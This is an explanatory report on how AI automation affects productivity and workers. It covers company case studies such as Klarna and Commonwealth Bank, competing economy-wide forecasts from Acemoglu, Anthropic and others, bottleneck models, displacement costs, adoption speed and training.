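The Swedish payments company Klarna has published the most detailed public figures on automated support. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time agents, and said customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11.

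The drop from 11 minutes to two reflects both the AI's speed and the easier chats it handles. The 11 minutes was an average over all chats, including the difficult ones that still go to people. Suppose the two-thirds that the AI took over used to last five minutes and the others 23, which gives an average of 11. The AI would then save customers three minutes on each chat it handles, not nine.

Klarna's estimate of 700 agents seems less likely to contain this error. It works out at about 3,300 chats per agent in the month, or roughly three minutes of working time per chat. Either Klarna allowed for the AI's chats being short, or it assumed that agents handle several chats at once.

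In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. It also kept its AI assistant, and that November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. It seems that the first cases Klarna automated brought a gain and some of the later ones did not, although news reports often treated the change as a failure of AI. In the terms used for driving, the marginal effect had turned negative, while the effect across all the replaced work may well have stayed positive.

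Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a more basic mistake when it announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer the phone. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the staff union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to cope with them. In August, Bloomberg and other outlets reported that the bank had apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs, and let the staff keep them.

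A quick calculation would have raised doubts that the 2,000 calls accounted for the work of 45 people. At 38 hours a week each, they provide about 1,700 hours of labour, so each call would have had to take 51 minutes. Even if agents spend only two-thirds of their time on calls, the figure is 34 minutes, and the calls a machine can handle are likely to be among the shortest.

Other companies have made large cuts without reversing them. In September 2025, CNBC reported an interview in which Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said AI agents had let it reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of those people to other work, such as sales, and stopped filling some vacancies. The cut shows that automation can replace a great deal of support work, but how much labour the company saved overall is unclear because some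 of it went elsewhere in the business. Salesforce also sells these agents, so it has a reason to present them well.

A company's own count of resolved enquiries can also overstate how much work the AI saves. Suppose a chatbot closes 600 of 1,000 enquiries, but 90 of those 600 customers give up and phone the next day. If the 600 enquiries would have taken an agent four minutes each, the company expects to save 2,400 minutes. If each of the 90 calls takes 12 minutes, because the customer is annoyed and the problem was harder than it looked, agents spend 1,080 minutes on them and the saving falls to 1,320. To measure the actual saving, the company has to follow each customer's problem until it is solved and compare the time agents spent on it with the time similar problems took before.

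## How far do economy-wide forecasts depend on which tasks come first?

Forecasters of national output usually multiply the amount of work AI will take over by a typical saving, so their forecasts also depend on which work it takes over. Published forecasts for the next ten years range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to more than 1. Several use the same formula, so the differences come mostly from its inputs.

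### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It gives the effect of cheaper tasks on total factor productivity (TFP). For small changes,

$$\text{rise in TFP} \approx \sum_i (\text{task } i\text{'s share of all costs}) \times (\text{proportional cost saving on task } i)$$

If bookkeeping makes up 4% of an economy's costs and software makes it 10% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 0.4%. To estimate this, forecasters don't need to know how firms rearrange their work afterwards. Firms that minimise costs already divide their workers and machines among tasks so that moving one more hour between tasks would gain almost nothing, and a small saving barely changes that.

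Under the theorem, the order in which tasks get cheaper does not affect the final total. Making bookkeeping cheaper and then cleaning adds as much as starting with cleaning. Order starts to matter when the savings are large, because a task that becomes very cheap may also become a much smaller share of total costs. The theorem also assumes that a worker's pay measures what the worker would produce elsewhere, so forecasts based on it leave out lost worker rents.

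### Acemoglu's 0.66%

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) used the theorem to forecast that AI will raise US TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

| Step | Figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 20% of the economy |
| Part of it worth automating within ten years | 23% | 4.6% of the economy |
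| Saving on labour costs in that part | 27% | |
| Labour's share of the costs | a little over half | 14.4% saving on all costs |
| Rise in TFP | 4.6% × 14.4% | 0.66% |

Three of these figures are averages that Acemoglu took from one setting and applied to another. The 20% comes from ratings of which tasks a 2023 language model could do or speed up, and the models have improved a lot since. The 23% is the share that *Beyond AI Exposure* found for computer vision. The share is probably higher for office work, because so many users split the cost of a language model.

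The 27% saving comes from a few experiments in which workers used AI, including the customer-support study. It measures augmentation, since the workers kept doing the tasks. When AI takes over a task completely, the firm can save nearly all the labour cost. If that happened in a tenth of the affected work and the rest saved 27%, the average saving would be 34% and the forecast would be 0.84%.

An average of 27% would still give the right total if the experiments had tested a fair sample of the tasks AI will affect. Acemoglu argues that they did not, because the tasks they tested are easy for AI to learn.

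An easy-to-learn task, in his sense, has an objective measure of success that an AI system can learn from, and the right action depends on few details of the situation. Resetting a customer's password is an example, because the customer can either log in afterwards or not. In a hard-to-learn task, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and no objective measure shows whether it was good. Advising a family firm on whether to sell itself to a rival is an example.

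Acemoglu expects AI to save less on hard-to-learn tasks, so he lowers his forecast to less than 0.53%. The forecast would fall by that much if, for example, about a quarter of the affected work were hard to learn and AI saved a quarter as much on it as on the rest.

The forecast covers AI doing or speeding up existing tasks. It leaves out improvements to work that machines already did, new tasks that AI creates, and faster scientific research, which Acemoglu thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. Even an accurate forecast of output is an incomplete guide to net benefit, because some new tasks, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online, could raise GDP and still leave people worse off. Acemoglu roughly estimates that such tasks might add 2% to GDP while reducing welfare by 0.72%.

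### The larger estimates

In a 2024 reply to Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of evidence. They calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points in annual TFP growth, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD published a range of 0.25 to 0.6 points the same year. The US Congressional Budget Office uses a figure closer to Acemoglu's. It assumes generative AI will add about 0.1 points a year, according to BMO, a Canadian bank.

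Anthropic produced a much larger figure in November 2025 from 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated how long the task in each conversation would take a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about an hour and a half, and AI cut that by about 80%. Anthropic then weighted each task by its share of US wages, counted no saving on tasks that didn't appear in its data, and assumed that everyone would adopt AI within ten years. The result was an extra 1.8% a year in labour productivity (output per hour of work), or about 1.1% a year in TFP.

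The following January, Anthropic adjusted the estimate to account for tasks that Claude fails. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) puts the corrected figure at 1.2 points of labour productivity using success rates from Claude's consumer service, and 1.0 using those from the interface for software developers, where the tasks are harder. The table puts all the forecasts on the same basis, using the ratio between Anthropic's own two figures to convert the corrected estimate.

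| Forecast | Extra TFP growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 |
| OECD economists | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 |
| Anthropic, first estimate | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, corrected for failures | 0.6 to 0.7 |

*AI Economics* (2026), which compares Acemoglu's forecast with Anthropic's, attributes the gap mainly to the saving on each task, and a rough calculation supports this. If every task in Anthropic's data had the average saving, Anthropic's first estimate would imply that AI affects about 11% of the wage bill, 2.4 times Acemoglu's 4.6%. The saving per task, as Anthropic counts it, is about six times his.

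Part of that factor of six comes from the choice of formula. Anthropic measures the gain on a task as the logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with it. For small savings the logarithm and the percentage are nearly equal, but an 80% saving, which makes a task five times as fast, counts as 161%. The 161% figure is right if people respond to the lower cost by having five times as much of the task done. If they want the same number of contracts and memos, the saving is only 80%. AI would then free about 9% of all working hours over the decade, and the first estimate of labour productivity growth would fall from 1.8 points to about 0.9, before any correction for failures.

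In its estimate, Anthropic also assumes that the conversations people have with Claude about a task are typical of every instance of that task. A lawyer who drafts ten contracts of equal length might give Claude the three standard ones and save 80% of the time on them. If AI would save only 20% on the other seven, the average saving across all ten is 38%, less than half the saving in the conversations. Anthropic also couldn't count the time people spend checking Claude's work after the conversation ends. It notes that randomised trials have found smaller savings, between 14% and 56%, and in some cases a loss of time.

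Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Anthropic held the models' abilities fixed for ten years. Even the January 2026 correction uses conversations from November 2025, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it describes. The errors may roughly cancel, but the method doesn't ensure that they do.

### Does "hard to learn" still mark the boundary?

Acemoglu's discount depends on AI doing the easy-to-learn tasks first, which would make early experiments overstate what it will save later. AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and in 2026 OpenAI apparently resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) cite that result as a sign that AI is speeding up research in their Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*.

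Neither achievement is easy in the everyday sense, but they count against only half of Acemoglu's definition. Working on a large, old program requires keeping track of a lot of context, which he expected to be an obstacle. The other half of his definition, which concerns whether success can be checked, has held up better. A programmer can run tests to see whether the code works, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line or by computer. AI has advanced fastest on problems where it can make many attempts and easily check which ones succeeded.

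So it is better to divide desk work by how quickly and easily someone can check the outcome. A bug fix may take minutes to check, while a hiring decision takes a year or two, and even then the manager can't see how the rejected candidate would have done. AI systems can learn from a thousand bug fixes in the time it takes to learn whether one hire worked out. A company's strategy is also hard to check, because it may succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

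This distinction has exceptions. Anyone can see whether a hotel room is clean, but cleaning it is still expensive to automate because the difficulty is physical. People also use AI heavily for letters and advice, even though they judge the answer by reading it and may never learn whether it was right. Complexity also still mattered in late 2025, when Claude succeeded less often on more complex work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

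How easily a task can be checked also affects what researchers can measure. Experiments on AI at work need a recordable outcome, such as problems solved per hour or tests passed, so the measured savings will tend to come from checkable tasks however good the models become. Acemoglu's worry that the experiments make AI look more useful than it is therefore remains reasonable, even though AI can now do some tasks that seemed beyond its abilities in 2024.

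Acemoglu's discount for hard-to-learn work matters less to his forecast than the other inputs do. If a quarter of the affected work were hard to learn and AI saved nothing on it, the total gain would fall only from 0.66% to about 0.5%. If half of the exposed work were worth automating, instead of 23%, the total would rise to 1.4%. If AI also saved 80% of labour costs on that work, the total would be 4.3% over the decade, or about 0.4 points a year, which is in the middle of the OECD economists' range. These figures are only illustrations. They use Acemoglu's formula unchanged, but the formula becomes doubtful when savings are that large.

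### Bottlenecks

Tasks are complements when having more of one makes the others more valuable. *AI Economics* (2026) points out that a lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has to meet clients and wait for court dates. The slow tasks become bottlenecks that limit how much the firm gains from speeding up the rest.

Suppose a surveying firm has 1,000 hours of labour a week, and each survey takes five hours visiting the house and five hours writing the report. In the middle column of the table, anyone can do either job, while in the last column half the staff can only visit and half can only write.

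| Technology | Surveys a week if staff can switch | Surveys a week if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| AI makes writing 10 times as fast | 182 | 100 |
| AI makes writing 100 times as fast | 198 | 100 |
| AI makes writing and visiting 10 times as fast | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first improvement in writing adds 82 surveys if staff can switch to visits. Making writing another ten times faster adds only 16, because nearly all the remaining time is spent on visits. Making visits ten times faster instead adds 818. If the writers can't do visits, AI that writes the reports adds no surveys until visits get faster too.

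An analyst who saw the first gain of 82% and expected another 82% gain from visits would predict 331 surveys, a third of the true number. In this example, the first gain is smaller than the second even though AI improves both tasks equally.

The logarithmic formula that Anthropic uses would predict a gain of 216% from faster writing and another 216% from faster visits. This is far too high for the first step and too low for the second, but the formula gives the correct total of 1,000 surveys once both are done. The same method could therefore overestimate the gains from ten years of partial automation and still give a good answer for the very long run.

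Economists describe how well one task can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. It is zero in the surveying firm, where no number of reports makes up for a missing visit. Tasks are complements when it is below one. Jones and Tonetti use a general form of the relationship, which for two tasks with outputs $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ is

$$Y = \left(Y_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + Y_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

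With $\sigma = 0.5$ this simplifies to $1/Y = 1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2$. If each task's output is 100, total output is 50. If AI makes the first task's output infinite, the total rises only to 100. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links, because the scarcest one limits the total.

They applied this model to American data from 1950 to 2023. When automation spreads gradually, the switch to a machine adds nothing to productivity by itself, as with so-so automation. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Within tasks, machine productivity grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. But improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little, because the remaining tasks are weak links that limit output. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the TFP growth in private business since then would not have happened.

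Those results depend on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks firms are automating at any given time have higher labour costs than average, which fits the cost test. To find out which tasks firms automated each year, they asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". The 87% is therefore less certain than its precision suggests, though the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on the exact number.

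For the future, they simulate an economy in which automation also speeds up research, and research leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only when the last weak links disappear. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth can't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. In these models, growth depends more on which tasks are automated last than on which are automated first.

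Critics think the last tasks will be automated sooner. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, but expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30%. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links.

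The evidence for weak links comes from the past, when every new machine left many tasks to people. It is good evidence about a partly automated economy, but is little help in predicting how long the remaining tasks will take to automate. Firms can also work around some bottlenecks. The surveying firm could avoid many visits by asking homeowners to send video, without needing a robot that can climb into an attic. Economy-wide measurements of $\sigma$ include the workarounds firms used in the past, but not ones that only became possible with AI.

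Weak links may also cause some of the harm to come earlier. Jones points out that when every link matters, damage to one can do great harm. An AI system that is good only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before AI has automated enough other work to speed up growth. An early estimate of net benefit could then miss both the largest gains and some of the largest losses.

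### When the remaining work gets better

Bottlenecks don't always make early gains small. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad step spoils the whole. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others.

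Suppose a consultant has ten hours for an analysis and a presentation. The quality of each is the hours spent on it divided by ten, and the quality of the whole product is the two multiplied together. Five hours on each gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If AI does the analysis at a quality of 0.3, the consultant can spend all ten hours on the presentation, which gives 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3. The client gets a better product even though the AI's analysis is worse than the consultant's.

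A task-by-task comparison would miss this gain, because it would show the AI doing worse than the person at the only task it does. It could also be wrong about who loses work. Gans and Goldfarb show that workers' income can rise when only some of their tasks are automated, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. They conclude that exposure measures that add up tasks will overstate displacement when tasks are complements. This applies to workers who keep a task the firm needs, not to a junior analyst whose whole job was the analysis and who has no presentations to spend more time on.

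With AI chains, too, the gain depends on how tasks fit together. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Demirer and colleagues also show that better AI can at first bring lower returns. Hulten's formula uses only each task's share of costs and the saving on it, so it leaves out both effects.

### What the productivity figures show

US labour productivity has grown faster since ChatGPT appeared. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck for CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts growth at about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% since 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, then revised this to 2.4% in December in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That revision is several times the yearly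 effect that Acemoglu predicts, so these figures could not confirm or refute his forecast for a single year.

The timing of the acceleration makes it harder to credit AI. Syverson (2026) points out that it began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and that it coincided with a rise in business formation and job changes after the pandemic. He adds that AI may be contributing now even if something else started it. Carollo and colleagues similarly find that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, but they think large and lasting effects are likely.

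Total factor productivity (TFP) has grown much less than output per hour. CSIS reports that a San Francisco Fed measure of TFP, which removes the effect of working people and equipment harder, rose only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. The economy has kept growing at about its earlier pace while working hours have grown far more slowly. Luck attributes this to firms letting go of workers they had kept on through 2020 and 2021 in case demand recovered.

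AI could produce the same pattern, since firms that adopt it seem to hire fewer juniors. If AI were the cause, though, hours should have grown least in the industries most exposed to it. CSIS tested six measures of exposure, including one based on about two million Claude conversations. None predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022 or which became more productive, but the number of surplus workers an industry had kept did predict the cutbacks. The industry productivity figures end in 2024, before the best AI agents, so the test rules out a large effect in the early years but not a more recent one.

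In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) of the Kansas City Fed found that industries that had adopted more AI did have faster productivity growth, though this explained little of the national increase. This conflicts less with the previous result than it seems to, because firms in exposed industries don't always adopt AI. Industries that adopt AI may also have been growing faster anyway.

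Workers' reports suggest a larger effect than the national data. American workers say generative AI saves about 2.2% of all working hours. If all of that time went into extra output, it would already have raised TFP by more than 1%, well above Acemoglu's limit for the whole decade. But workers may overestimate the time they save or spend it on things that don't raise output, and bottlenecks elsewhere in the firm can keep the rest from adding to output.

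Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in July that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (quoted in Feng, 2026, *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai). He divided firms into those whose productivity has fallen while they work out how to use AI, those that hardly use it, and perhaps 10% that have made large gains. If firms were equally large and 10% of them gained 8%, 15% lost 2% and the rest stayed the same, the total gain would be 0.5%. Applying that average to the firms that have yet to adopt AI would badly understate the eventual gain if they came to resemble the successful 10%, but it might be about right if many of them never got past the losses.

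In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) wrote that by November the signs of higher productivity were still "debatable and not large". He found a clearer effect on demand. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when combined with the stock market boom. The effect is small relative to the spending because firms import most of the equipment. Because it comes from building data centres and from shareholders feeling richer, it would have appeared in GDP even if AI had not yet done any task better or more cheaply than a person.

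## What do displaced workers lose, and how much of the gain does that cancel?

Many people whose work AI takes over will produce less afterwards. Some will spend months out of work, some will take jobs that make little use of what they know, and some will never work again. Most output forecasts leave out these losses because they assume that displaced workers go on to produce as much somewhere else. An estimate of the net benefit should subtract the losses, except for the part that other people gain.

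### Transfers and real losses

When a displaced worker moves to a job where they produce less, society loses the difference, as it does when automation removes a worker rent. Suppose a company replaces a claims clerk who earns $50,000 a year with AI that costs $10,000, saving $40,000. If the clerk's next job pays $35,000, the clerk loses $15,000, so society gains $25,000.

If a clerk keeps the same job but the company uses the threat of AI to cut the clerk's salary from $50,000 to $45,000, the clerk loses $5,000 and the company or its customers gain $5,000. Economists call this a transfer, and it leaves the net benefit unchanged. The same is true when warehouse workers' wages fall because displaced clerks compete for their jobs. Unemployment benefit is also a transfer, from taxpayers to the unemployed.

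Idle time, wasted skill and poorer health are real losses, because nobody gains what the worker loses. But people who stop working get some value from their free time. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) values that time at 58% of the pay they give up, based on an experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of wages and hours. The paper counts this value only for people who have left the workforce, since looking for work is not leisure.

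Whether transfers really cancel out is partly an ethical question. A simple sum counts a dollar the same whoever gets it, so it shows whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, not whether they will. A weighted sum counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person:

$$\text{weight on a dollar} = \left(\frac{\text{reference income}}{\text{person's income}}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

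With $\varepsilon = 0$, all dollars count equally. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a reference income of $50,000, a dollar for a shareholder who earns $200,000 counts as 25 cents. The clerk's $5,000 pay cut is then a net loss of $3,750 if the money goes to that shareholder, and no net loss if it goes to customers who earn as much as the clerk. Data can't settle how large $\varepsilon$ should be, but an analyst can give the unweighted total and show how much extra weight on the losers would reverse it.

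### What losing a job costs

Much of the evidence comes from mass layoffs, in which good workers lose their jobs along with bad ones. The best-known study, published in 1993 by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, followed long-tenured workers in Pennsylvania who had left struggling firms. In the long term, they earned an average of about 25% less per year. They had know-how and seniority that other employers didn't pay for.

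*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews the later research. Losses can last 15 to 20 years, and displaced workers also have a higher risk of death. Displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 are 16 percentage points less likely to find another job than those aged 35 to 44. One study found that older workers lost more than twice as much in earnings as younger ones. Another found that young displaced men earned 18% less at first and 9% less after five years.

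Studies disagree about whether more educated workers lose more when they are displaced. One found that graduates' wages fell by 20%, compared with 3% for high school dropouts, perhaps because employers had invested more in training the graduates. A Swedish study found smaller losses among the more educated. The kind of job people move to may matter more than their education. Those who moved to more demanding work caught up within seven years, while those who moved to less demanding work never did.

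None of this research covers people who fail to get a first job, although reduced hiring explains most of the 19% employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young people in exposed occupations. The nearest comparison is graduating in a recession. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that a typical recession cut Canadian graduates' initial earnings by about 9%, and that the loss halved within five years and disappeared after ten. The total loss was a little under half a year's pay per graduate. But employers start hiring again after a recession, and they may not bring back junior jobs that AI has taken over.

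### Which exposed workers could move easily?

Manning and Aguirre estimated how well workers in 356 US occupations could cope with losing their jobs. Their index gives equal weight to savings, how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other jobs, the density of the local labour market, and age. They compared the index with a standard measure of exposure to AI.

Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of all the workers studied, are in the bottom quarter for adaptability. Most of them work in clerical and administrative jobs.

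| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Percentile for capacity to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretaries and assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Receptionists | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Computer systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

However, the index combines how much workers would lose with how well they could bear the loss, and a net-benefit sum needs to keep these separate. Across occupations, exposure correlates more strongly with savings (0.59) than with transferable skills (0.23). Savings help cover living costs during a job search but do little to raise the next wage. In one of the studies Manning and Aguirre review, severance worth two months' pay let people search for longer without noticeably raising what they earned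 afterwards. A marketing manager with savings could therefore lose as many dollars as a secretary but suffer less hardship. The manager's advantage would be smaller in an unweighted sum of dollar losses than the index suggests.

The measure of transferable skills also relies on the jobs available today. A financial analyst's skills resemble those of many other office workers, but if AI takes over much of that work at once, there will also be fewer of the jobs an analyst could most easily move into. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge this limit and don't predict who will lose a job.

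### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

Workers can also gain or lose while keeping their jobs. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect depends on whether a machine takes over the expert part of a job or the part almost anybody could do. Automating the easy tasks leaves work that fewer people can do, so wages rise and employment falls. Automating the expert tasks lets more people qualify, which lowers wages and raises employment.

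Computers took over routine work from both bookkeepers and stock clerks. Bookkeepers mostly lost their simpler tasks, such as recording transactions, and were left with solving problems. Stock clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as calculating prices, and kept counting, weighing and shelving.

| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
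|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and rated the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. They acknowledge that bookkeeping may also have shrunk simply because each bookkeeper now does so much more that firms need fewer of them. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, who once had to know the streets. Satellite navigation automated that expertise, which lowered pay but led to many more drivers.

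Much of what the existing taxi drivers lost is a transfer, because passengers pay less and newcomers get work they couldn't have done before. The bookkeepers' 39% pay rise is harder to interpret because it covers only people who were still bookkeepers in 2018. An analyst who looked only at wages within the occupation would miss the losses of anyone who left because they couldn't manage the harder work.

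*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) uses the job histories of Americans in a long-running survey to estimate how good people are at different tasks, then simulates what happens when language models take over information processing. In the simulation, exposed office workers who are best at processing records leave their jobs and lose pay, while those who are best with customers stay and gain. The largest gains go to newcomers whose weakness at record-keeping had kept them out of these jobs.

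Suppose two clerks each spend half their time on records and half with customers. One is worth $30 an hour on records and $18 with customers. For the other, the values are reversed, so both earn $24. When AI takes over the records, the clerk who is better with customers earns $30. The other would earn only $18 with customers, so she leaves for a job that pays $20. The average wage in the occupation rises by 25%, from $24 to $30, but the two clerks' average wage rises by only 4%, to $25.

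Language models could have both effects. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) note that the same technology can make elite occupations harder to enter and others easier to enter. We therefore can't infer the effect on pay from an exposure score, which counts how many tasks AI could do but doesn't identify which ones.

### Does it matter how fast AI arrives?

A town can absorb 100 displaced workers a year for ten years more easily than 1,000 in one year. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in 2011 that losing a job in a mass layoff cost American men the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' when it was above 8%.

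Levy Yeyati's model estimates what this means for AI. AI eventually does 35% of all work, and a tenth of that has already switched. On the slow path, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, while on the fast path it takes 4.4 years. Both paths displace the same number of people, who then join a queue for retraining and new work. The share of them who find a new job each year, as a rate, is

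$$r = 1.26 \times \frac{1-e^{-x}}{x}$$

where $x$ measures how long the queue is relative to the number of people the system can handle. In the main version it can handle at most 2.6% of the workforce a year. When the queue is almost empty, people wait about nine and a half months on average. If 2% of the workforce is queueing, the wait is about 15 months, and at 10% it is four years. As waits lengthen, more people give up and retire or claim disability benefits. The share who leave the workforce for good rises from 8% on the slow path to 26% on the fast one.

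Fast adoption also brings the gains from AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that this is worth the extra losses only if full adoption produces a one-off rise in labour productivity of at least 7.2%, or 12.0% if only market output is counted and free time is given no value. These thresholds apply to speeding up adoption, not to adopting AI at all.

| Assumption changed | Threshold for faster adoption |
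|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Twice the retraining capacity | 3.4% |
| Half the retraining capacity | 9.0% |
| Free time worth 72% of lost pay instead of 58% | 6.1% |
| Free time worth 30% | 9.5% |
| AI eventually does 25% of work instead of 35% | 3.8% |
| AI eventually does 45% of work | 9.9% |

Nobody has measured the retraining capacity, so the 7.2% is more an illustration of a mechanism than an estimate. At very low capacity the threshold falls again, to 7.6%, because many people give up regardless of which path AI takes. The model also assumes that every automated job puts somebody in the queue, whereas firms have so far mostly cut hiring.

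The threshold is easier to judge as a saving per job. Workers get 60% of output in the model, so 7.2% of output is 12% of all wages. That saving must come from the 31.5% of work that has yet to switch, so AI must save about 38% of the pay of the workers it replaces. The figure is 28% if AI eventually does a quarter of all work, and 41% if it does 45%. The 27% saving in Acemoglu's forecast would fall short in all three cases, while an 80% saving would be well above the threshold, so rushing is a mistake mainly when AI is only modestly cheaper than the workers it replaces.

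Firms have little reason to take the queue into account. In the model, laying off one more worker at the peak costs everybody else in the queue a total of 1.29 years' average earnings, because they all wait longer. Laying off that worker five years later would cost them 0.46 years' earnings. A firm that saves slightly by automating now will not wait, even though the delay would benefit society.

### Do layoffs destroy the demand that firms depend on?

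Displaced workers also spend less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competing firms automate too much because each firm keeps all the savings from its own automation but bears only a fraction of the sales lost as a result.

In the model's illustrative example, a worker gets $100 for a task that AI can do for $30, so the firm saves $70 by automating it. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest in the same industry, which therefore loses $35 of sales. If seven equal firms share the market, the one that automates loses only $5 of those sales. Each further task also costs more to hand over to AI than the one before. If the firms decided together, they would weigh the $70 saving against the full $35 loss and stop when handing over the next task cost $35. Acting separately, each firm counts only its own $5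 loss and continues until that cost reaches $65. In the model, the firms therefore automate 65% of their tasks instead of 35%, which leaves both workers and owners with less money.

An agreement among firms to limit automation wouldn't last, because each firm gains by breaking it whatever the others do. A universal basic income wouldn't change a firm's decision to automate, since it would raise the firm's sales by the same amount however much the firm automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, which would be $30 in this example.

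The weakest premise is that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry. If they spend half of it there, as workers do with their pay, the $70 saving brings back $35 of sales and the problem disappears. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that when AI saves little, owners' spending replaces only part of the lost sales. If AI costs $60 instead of $30, for example, owners would have to spend 87.5% of the $40 saving in the industry to replace them all. But the model also ignores spending by whoever receives the $60, such as the AI company's staff.

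Another problem with the basic model is that firms make the same quantity of goods however much they automate, so lower spending reduces prices, not output. Customers get the same goods for less, so much of the revenue firms lose is a transfer to customers. The paper acknowledges that, in a version with more productive AI, its measure of welfare understates what people can buy.

Subtracting both workers' lost earnings and lost sales from the net benefit would therefore be wrong, unless total spending falls and puts other people out of work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a good test, which is to check whether profits fall in industries where many firms are laying people off at once. They say layoffs aren't yet large enough for such a fall to show.

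### Who trains the next experts?

When AI takes over beginners' work, the firm saves money today but may have fewer experts later. Training is expensive, and firms hesitate to pay for it when a rival can hire the trained worker away. Beginners usually can't pay for it themselves, so the income from their work funds it. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews. If AI reviews the contracts for a few dollars, the firm loses the income that paid for teaching the associate.

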